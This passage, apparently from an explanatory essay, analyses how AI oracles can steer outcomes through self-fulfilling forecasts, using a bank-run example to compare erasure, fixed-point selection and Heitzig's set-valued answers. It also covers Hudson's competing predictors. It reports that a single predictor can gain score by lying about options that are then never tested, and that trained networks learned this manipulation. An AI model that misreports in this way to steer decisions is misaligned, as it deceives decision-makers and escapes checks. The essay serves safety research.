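The entrant later corrected this because many other possible worlds could also have high expected scores. The argument holds only to the extent that the oracle is mostly uncertain about things its prediction would influence and that self-confirming predictions score better than any alternative.

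The form of the question also affects the answer. Suppose an oracle must name which of ten banks will fail, and scores a point if it is right. There is a 30 percent chance that depositors panic about the best-known bank and make it fail. Otherwise, each bank is equally likely to fail. The best-known bank therefore has a 37 percent chance of failing, and the others have 7 percent each. The oracle names the best-known bank, and publishing that answer could start the panic. If another bank's accounts implied a 60 percent chance of failure, the oracle would name that bank instead. An oracle that reports a probability under a proper scoring rule does not have this bias. If a run has probability 0.1 in half of the possible erased worlds and 0.9 in the other half, the oracle reports 0.5.

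As a safeguard, the entrant proposed a second oracle that predicts the first one's score and whose answers are erased in the same episodes. Users would discard any answer whose predicted score was too far below the maximum. This could backfire if a rival's forecasts had contaminated the training. If the maximum quadratic score is 1 and users allow a shortfall of 0.3, they would discard the uncontaminated answer of 0.3, which scores 0.58, and keep the contaminated answer of 0.103, which scores 0.81.

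### Erasing answers together

If the two newspapers use the same random draw, the device erases both answers or neither. Nobody reads a forecast in an erased month, so both oracles learn 0.3 again. Partial coordination gives answers in between. The table's first column is the chance that the rival's answer is also erased when an oracle's own answer is.

| Chance that the rival's answer is also erased | Answers on which training can settle |
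|---|---|
| 1% (independent draws) | 0.103 or 0.882 |
| 5% | 0.117 |
| 50% | 0.249 |
| 90% | 0.294 |
| 100% (shared draw) | 0.3 |

A chance of 5 percent is already enough to remove the high answer, but recovering something close to 0.3 requires almost complete coordination.

Rival developers would have to tell each other what their customers were asking and agree on when two differently worded questions count as the same. They would need to seal both answers before an unpredictable draw and, after an erasure, keep them sealed until the outcome was known. Each would be tempted to cheat, because a developer that published its answer while its rival stayed silent would have the only public forecast. The arrangement could also fail if a third developer refused to take part. If that developer's oracle were as influential and used independent erasures, the other two oracles would again learn 0.103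 or 0.882.

A single developer can more easily group related questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow one erasure to cover m questions, with the reward

R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + … + S(F_m, o_m)).

They propose this as a way to ask more questions, but it also prevents answers within the group from leaking information about one another. The group would have to include every question whose answer could reveal the hidden forecast, including any that people ask later in the month.

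In *Contest*, one participant suggested a broader rule for a related problem. Whenever an oracle that forecasts N days ahead has an erasure, people stop using oracles for N days, and insurance pays for the disruption. This would soon become impractical if erasure were drawn separately for each question. An oracle that answers 100 questions a month, each with a 1 percent chance of erasure, has at least one erasure in 63 percent of months. A single draw for the whole month would reduce that to 1 percent of months, but developers would then wait more than eight years on average for each erased month to train on.

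Shared erasure also makes it harder for people to use the oracle to produce its own training answers. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed that after an erasure, a person should answer the question with the oracle's help on subquestions. Dai worried that the oracle might slant those answers to make the main one easier to predict. Hubinger suggested rewarding the oracle only when all the subquestions also had erasures. With three subquestions and independent 1 percent draws, all four erasures would occur together once in 100 million attempts. A shared draw would make them occur together often enough, but Dai pointed out that people would then have to work through the whole tree of subquestions themselves. The tree grows exponentially, so they would run out of resources, and the oracle would have no useful answer to predict.

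A commenter under *Oracle paper* suggested another design, in which the oracle assumes that all its future answers will be erased, so that users could safely repeat questions. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be predicting a strange world, because n erasures in a row have a probability of only εⁿ and would probably leave the user very frustrated. He preferred lowering ε to allowing repeated questions. A smaller ε would make a ban on repeated questions easier to tolerate, but it wouldn't help against an independent rival. If both newspapers lowered their erasure probability to 0.1 percent, 0.3 would have even less weight in T(p).

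### Predicting a world without oracles

Designers could instead ask what would happen if no oracle existed. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that removing only the oracle being asked isn't enough, because people in that imagined world would still want an answer, and the oracle may predict that they build another one. That oracle would predict a world without itself, in which people build yet another, and so on. The answers passed back along this chain may again reach a fixed point.

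Oracles must therefore be impossible in the imagined world. This requires distinguishing them from other predictors, such as trading programs and people, whose forecasts can also come true because others act on them. A world without any predictors would be too different from ours to be useful for many questions.

There is also no clear way to train an oracle to predict a world where oracles are impossible. A device can hide one answer, but it can't make oracles impossible in randomly chosen months and record what happens. Hudson and Treutlein warn that when nobody can check an imagined outcome, training may favour a version of the world that is less accurate but easier to predict.

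*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by placing them only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to choose its answer. Designers could specify that nobody reads any oracle's answer in that world. The oracle would still need to predict how people behave there, and it might have to learn this from months when people read forecasts.

Better records would make this easier. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* trains its predictor on a fixed dataset, so the predictor's published answers can't feed back into the same training run. Other forecasters may still have influenced the events in the dataset, but the paper's method records claims with their source and date. If the newspapers' data included every forecast depositors read, an oracle could learn to distinguish a month with no forecast from one in which a rival had printed 0.1. It would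 still need enough months without forecasts to learn from, or a reliable way to infer what happens in them.

The simpler oracle that Hudson and Treutlein suggest as a cut-off could also replace the missing oracle in erased episodes. A newspaper could train for this by printing the old statistical model's forecast of 0.2 in every erased month, whereas it couldn't train for a world where oracles are impossible. Readers would still get a forecast, so the newspaper would have less reason to ask again. A rival with independent erasures could still contaminate those months.

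## Can the choice among fixed points be taken away from the oracle?

Designers can take the choice away from the oracle, but most ways of doing so give it to someone or something else. They also tend to require knowing what would follow announcements that the newspaper never prints, and no one can check the predictor's claims about those against an outcome.

### Separating the prediction from the choice

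*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* splits the newspaper's question into many smaller ones. A surrounding program asks the predictor how likely a run would be if the paper announced 0.1, how likely if it announced 0.2, and so on. In symbols, the predictor estimates

Q(y | x, do(announce q)),

where y is the run, x is what people know about the bank, and q is a hypothetical announcement. The program then looks for values of q that satisfy

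q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)).

If the predictor is accurate, its estimates match the reaction function f, and the program finds the fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. It picks one by the explicit, audited criteria mentioned earlier. One criterion the paper allows is a preference for the lowest predicted probability of harm, which selects 0.1.

The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that the announcement comes from outside and gives no information about the bank. When newspapers print 0.9, the bank usually has terrible accounts. A predictor that treated a hypothetical 0.9 as an ordinary observation would therefore infer that the accounts were terrible, and would overestimate how much damage the printing itself does. To prevent this, the paper requires a hypothetical announcement to change the predictor's beliefs only about later events, not about the accounts.

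Asking the questions this way also gives the predictor a unique target. "How likely is a run, given that we will print your answer?" has three right answers because the answer is also one of the causes. "How likely is a run if we print 0.9?" has one, since the announcement is now part of the question. Given a prior P₀ and a dataset D, Bayes' rule yields a single probability for each q,

P₀(y | x, do(announce q), D),

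and the training objective reaches its minimum only when the predictor reports these probabilities. The predictor can say 0.1 for an announcement of 0.1 and 0.9 for an announcement of 0.9 without contradicting itself. A unique target can still be wrong, though. Where the dataset contains few published forecasts, the prior does most of the work.

The fixed dataset described earlier keeps the outcomes of announcements out of training. No causal model the predictor considers may let the predictor's announcements influence the records in that dataset. When training simulates the effects of an announcement, the software blocks any learning signal from passing back through the announcement into the predictor. Developers may add later outcomes to a larger dataset for a future training run.

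Choosing 0.1 because it makes a run unlikely is still steering, as defined earlier, but the design moves the steering into a program whose criteria people can read and dispute. This is an improvement, and for the bank it is probably enough, since almost everyone prefers no run. The design would be harder to accept for an election forecast with two self-fulfilling answers, one for each candidate, because whoever writes the criteria would be deciding the election.

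If no fixed point exists, the program can announce the forecast q that is closest to the probability resulting from its announcement. In the earlier example, the government guarantees all deposits once the published probability reaches 0.5, which cuts the chance of a run from 0.7 to 0.1. With forecasts in whole percentages, the smallest mismatch is 0.21, at a forecast of 0.49, which leaves the chance of a run at 0.7. Announcing 0.5 would trigger the guarantee, but the mismatch would be 0.4. Minimising the mismatch is therefore a bad criterion here, even if it is transparent and audited, because it makes a run seven times as likely as announcing 0.5 would.

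The paper's guardrail would help in some of these cases. For the original bank, the chance of a run is 0.3 if the forecast is withheld and 0.9 if a forecast of 0.9 is released, so releasing it multiplies the odds of a run by 21. A guardrail with any reasonable threshold would block that forecast.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes a rule that leaves nothing to decide once a question has arrived. The oracle reports a set C of probabilities instead of a single number, so the reaction function must also take sets as inputs. f(C) is the probability of the event after the oracle announces C, and f(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, is the probability after the oracle declines to answer.

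Requiring only that f(C) lie in C, so that the announced set contains the true probability, is too weak. The full range from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement but gives readers no information. For the bank, the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet it and have no member in common, so there is no smallest acceptable set to report. The requirement also does not cover readers who narrow the answer down. Someone told "between 0.1 and 0.5" may decide to act on 0.5 alone, and the resulting probability may then fall outside the announced range.

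Heitzig calls a set strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Whichever part C′ of the answer readers settle on, the resulting probability is in C. Each probability in C also results from readers settling on some part of the answer.

F(C) denotes the set on the right-hand side, so the strongly self-consistent sets are the fixed points of F. Enlarging C gives it more subsets, so F(C) can only grow or stay the same. The Knaster–Tarski theorem applies to operators that preserve order like this, and it guarantees a least fixed point, which is contained in every other fixed point. The oracle reports that set. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this one doesn't require continuity, so an answer exists even for the bank with the deposit guarantee. If a run has probability 0.7 when the oracle announces nothing, and the government responds to the highest probability announced, the least fixed point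 is {0.1, 0.7}. Depositors learn that the probability of a run is one of these two values, and no one could truthfully tell them much more.

Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, builds up the least fixed point. The first step gives f(∅), the no-information baseline, so the baseline always belongs to the answer. Each later step adds the reactions to every combination of the numbers already found. If these numbers approach a limit without reaching it, Heitzig adds the limit too, because someone who kept correcting the forecast would arrive at that equilibrium.

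#### The startup

In Heitzig's example of the founder and her investors, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-fulfilling, 0.8 is unstable, and the baseline is 0.4. Heitzig also has to specify how people react to a range. Ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls the probability towards 0.4, more strongly for wider ranges:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) · g(m) + 0.6w · 0.4,

where m is the midpoint of the range, w is its width, and g is the reaction to a single number.

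The first step gives {0.40}. The second adds 0.31, the reaction to announcing 0.40. The third adds 0.23, the reaction to 0.31 alone, and 0.27, the reaction to 0.31 and 0.40 together. When run to the end on a fine grid, the process produces every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. The gaps are real, and their number grows as the grid becomes finer. It would be hard to explain to a founder why 0.40 is a possible chance of success and 0.39 perhaps isn't.

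This least answer leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, which repeated correction from 0.4 never reaches. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that starts from the baseline together with every self-fulfilling number and gives the interval [0.10, 0.90]. Announcing that range leaves the founder with a 41 percent chance of success, almost the same as with no announcement. Heitzig leaves open which version is canonical. A rule fixes both answers in advance, so the oracle has no discretion, but the designers still have to choose between the two versions.

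#### From the baseline to the equilibrium

The gaps disappear if the oracle may report only intervals. Under two conditions, the answer then becomes very simple. The reaction g to a single number must be continuous and must never fall as the number rises. And announcing a range must never provoke a reaction outside the span of reactions to the individual numbers in it. Heitzig proves that the least interval then runs from the baseline a to p*, the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from a:

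[min(a, p*), max(a, p*)].

The proof uses the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)) and so on. Because g never decreases, the sequence moves in one direction and converges to p*. Each step extends the interval to include the newest number, and no number in the interval can produce a reaction beyond p*.

The second condition fails in the startup case for narrow ranges near 1, but a direct calculation shows that the condition holds between 0.1 and 0.4. The interval rule therefore gives [0.10, 0.40].

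For the bank, suppose that declining to answer has the same effect as an erasure, so the baseline is 0.3. Repeated correction leads from there to 0.1, and the oracle reports [0.1, 0.3]. (The reaction function's slight dip near zero doesn't matter, because the interval doesn't extend that far.) If depositors satisfy the second condition, the chance of a run after the paper prints this range is between 0.1 and 0.246. A depositor learns that the bank will probably survive now that everyone has read the forecast. The bank supervisor also learns the chance of a run in a month without a forecast, which is the top of the range.

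This result depends heavily on the assumption about silence. In an erased month, depositors may not notice that a forecast is missing. If the newspaper instead printed "our oracle declined to answer", some of them would suspect that the bank was in trouble. Suppose that made a run 65 percent likely. The baseline would then lie above the unstable point at 0.6, and the oracle would report [0.65, 0.9] for the same bank. Nobody would have chosen this range for its effects, but whether the forecast was reassuring or alarming would have depended on how the newspaper reports refusals.

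The even-handed interval for the bank is [0.1, 0.9]. It doesn't depend on such habits as long as the baseline lies inside it. But it leaves the choice among fixed points to the depositors, who may read it as "up to 90 percent".

Heitzig suggests that the rule could be one of the written criteria in the design with a separate program. A network would predict the probability of a run for each hypothetical report, and a search outside the network would find the least interval. Developers could score the network on accuracy alone, as long as no learning signal passes back through the search. However, that program releases one number, while Heitzig's rule produces a set. The guardrail could still use a set by comparing the highest probability of harm in it with the guardrail's threshold and referring doubtful cases to a person.

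### Asking questions that leave nothing to choose

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids fixed points by placing erasures only in the oracle's planning world, where people always see a blank screen. The answer for the bank is 0.3, as it was with real erasures, and the same objection applies, that it describes the wrong world.

With this method, the newspaper never has to give up a forecast, but the learner never observes a blank screen, so it has to extrapolate. The paper suggests learning from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question. If the oracle spent March forecasting rainfall, depositors learned nothing from it about the bank, which is close to seeing a blank. But newspapers ask about a bank when there are rumours about it. The rainfall months would therefore be calmer than the months when the newspaper asks about the bank, and an oracle that failed to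 allow for this would report less than 0.3. Random erasure avoids this bias because the device picks months regardless of rumours.

Users can make the choice themselves if the oracle reports fixed points and they ask it only questions with a single, desirable one. This is the restriction mentioned earlier, which Oesterheld and colleagues also suggest. The original bank question doesn't meet this condition, but it could with a smaller audience. Suppose a newsletter with fewer readers moved the chance of a run only 80 percent as far from 0.3 as the newspaper does. The slope of the reaction would then peak at 0.996, just under Banach's limit of 1, so the only self-fulfilling forecast would be about 0.17.

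To apply this restriction, someone has to know how steep the reaction is for every possible announcement. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the reaction function and that the people asking don't. Unless users have their own evidence about how readers behave, they would have to rely on the oracle to tell them whether it is safe to use.

### Estimates that no outcome checks

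Each month the newspaper prints one forecast and sees one outcome. If it prints 0.9, the outcome is evidence about f(0.9) but not direct evidence about f(0.1). Heitzig lists as an open question how to estimate f for other reports when only the report actually made "ever gets labelled by an outcome". Set-valued answers make the problem worse, because there are 101 forecasts in whole percentages but 5,151 intervals with whole-percentage endpoints.

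A predictor with biased estimates could therefore influence which fixed point is selected, even though it doesn't make the selection. A small bias can be enough. Between 0.1 and 0.6, the bank's reaction function f lies below the announced number, but never by more than 0.054. Suppose the predictor overestimates f by 0.06 for every announcement up to 0.5, and that the excess then shrinks steadily to zero at 0.9. The estimated curve stays above the diagonal until 0.9, so 0.9 is the only fixed point the program can find. A rule to choose the least harmful fixed point makes no difference, because the program has only one candidate. The newspaper prints 0.9 and runs follow 90 percent of the time, so the forecaster appears perfectly calibrated.

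The table shows what this bias would do to each design (these are new calculations for the bank).

| Design | Who or what selects | Answer with accurate estimates | Answer with the biased estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate program, least harm | audited criteria | 0.1 | 0.9, or none if a guardrail blocks it |
| Least interval | a fixed rule and the baseline | [0.1, 0.3] | [0.3, 0.9] |
| Erasure in a planning world | the designers, by choosing that world | 0.3 | 0.3 |
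| Unique fixed points only | users, by choosing questions | question refused | 0.9, if users accept it |

The interval flips to the other side of the baseline because the biased predictor's output for an announcement of 0.3 is 0.306 instead of 0.246, so repeated correction starts by raising the announcement. This error is also harder to detect than a wrong number, because many different outcomes are compatible with "between 30 and 90 percent".

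Erasure in a planning world avoids this particular bias because it doesn't use the reaction function. But an error in predicting what happens when the screen is blank directly causes an error in the oracle's answer, and no blank month ever occurs to correct it. Real erasures are better in this respect because they provide a check on the number the oracle gives.

The guardrail limits the damage in the first row. The biased predictor is right about what happens if the paper prints 0.9, and data from past months without forecasts can keep it right about the 0.3 chance of a run when the paper prints no forecast. Going from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies the odds by 21, so the guardrail withholds the forecast. The bank then faces a 30 percent chance of a run, compared with 10 percent if the paper had printed 0.1. The paper would print 0.9 only if the predictor were also wrong about something that can be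 checked against outcomes.

If a program selects q because q is predicted to come true once announced, publishing q tests that prediction. False predictions about rejected answers can go undetected because those answers are never published. The harmful errors are predictions that are too pessimistic about good answers.

### Setting predictors against each other

A predictor trying to maximise its score has a reason to make such claims. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is one predictor and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) retells their example, in which one option leads to a good outcome 50 percent of the time and a second does so 25 percent of the time. An honest predictor gets the first option chosen and has an expected logarithmic score of −0.69.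 If it claims that the first succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the decision-maker takes the second, and the false claim is never tested. The predictor's expected score improves to −0.56 because the second option's outcome is easier to predict.

Hudson's remedy is to use two predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the other's. An option that is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so the gain cancels and neither predictor benefits from influencing which option the decision-maker takes. When the two disagree about an option, the decision-maker believes the more favourable report.

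In the bank example, the editor's options would be to print 0.1, print 0.9 or print nothing, and the predictors would give the editor their estimates in private. Suppose one predictor falsely says that printing 0.1 would make a run 90 percent likely, and the other honestly says 10 percent. The editor believes the second and prints 0.1. Under the quadratic score, the honest predictor expects 0.82 and the dishonest one −0.46, so the lie transfers 1.28 points to the rival. If both lied, either could gain by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the option they would have taken with full information, and both predictors are honest about that option.

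The editor has to choose only among fixed points. An editor who just wanted the fewest runs would do best to print 0, which makes a run 8 percent likely. Depositors would then read a false headline, even if competition had given the editor honest estimates.

A predictor gains nothing by lying about options that aren't taken, but it may lose nothing either. Very large lies are risky because a rival can make the option look attractive and then predict it better. Hudson shows that if the decision is partly random, a predictor does strictly better by being honest about every option that has a chance of being taken. With a single predictor, all options need such a chance, including terrible ones, but with two, the decision-maker can limit the randomness to options they would be willing to take anyway.

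Hudson tested the idea on small networks that predicted eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. Networks trained without competition learned to manipulate the decision-maker's choice. They became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all the actions fell sharply after an early rise. With competition, accuracy across all the actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. In networks that had already learned to manipulate, making two slightly different predictions from the same network compete removed the manipulation faster than training with no opportunity to influence the choice. In the main experiments, the simulated decision-maker had some chance of taking any action, which favours honest predictions about rejected actions, but Hudson reports no major change when it could take only the better half of the actions.

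The theorems assume that both predictors know the true probabilities. If one predicts the effects of printing 0.9 much better than its rival does, but has no such advantage for 0.1, it can gain by getting 0.9 printed. Competition is also a weaker defence against errors that both predictors have learned from the same data than against deliberate lies. Two copies of the predictor with the six-point bias would agree every month and each score zero, and neither would detect that it could score higher by reporting something else.

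### Checking the missing estimates

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives several reasons to expect the unchecked estimates to be reasonable. The first is the sparsity bound described earlier, but that bound does little to rule out a six-point error about one bank, because such an error can arise without motive or coordination.

A second reason is that the predictor can't treat the effects of unannounced answers as unrelated to its training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event. Whatever makes depositors queue after reading a newspaper forecast has also affected how people responded to rumours, credit ratings and other people's forecasts. The paper also proposes creating small, harmless situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to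 the training data. A predictor that was wrong about f(0.1) would tend to be wrong about some of these recorded cases, which would raise its training loss. How much this helps depends on how closely the recorded cases resemble the bank, since players who stand to lose five dollars may not react like depositors who could lose their savings.

The most direct reply is for the newspaper to print an untested forecast, one the program did not select, in a small random share of months and record the outcome. Printing 0.3 would be enough to expose the biased predictor, which predicts that this forecast would lead to 0.306 when it actually leads to 0.246. About 206 such months would make the gap twice its standard error. If one forecast in ten were a test, that would take around 2,060 questions about similar banks.

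Nobody would want to repeat the test with 0.9, because printing that forecast would cause runs. But the claims that need testing are the pessimistic ones about reassuring forecasts, and those forecasts are relatively safe to print. Random publication would also require the newspaper to print some forecasts it knew were inaccurate. Once depositors learned this, they might trust all its forecasts less, which would change the reaction function the newspaper was trying to measure.

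Disagreement between predictors could help decide which forecasts to test. Hudson analyses a rule under which the decision-maker always takes an option that the predictors disagree about, whenever there is one. If the predictors are perfectly informed, this rule makes honesty strictly best for every option. If they make even slight errors, the decision-maker takes more or less arbitrary options, so the rule is unsuitable for choosing what a newspaper prints about a bank. An editor could use a milder version, training several predictors on different data and testing only forecasts that the editor would be content to see come true and whose effects the predictors disagree about.
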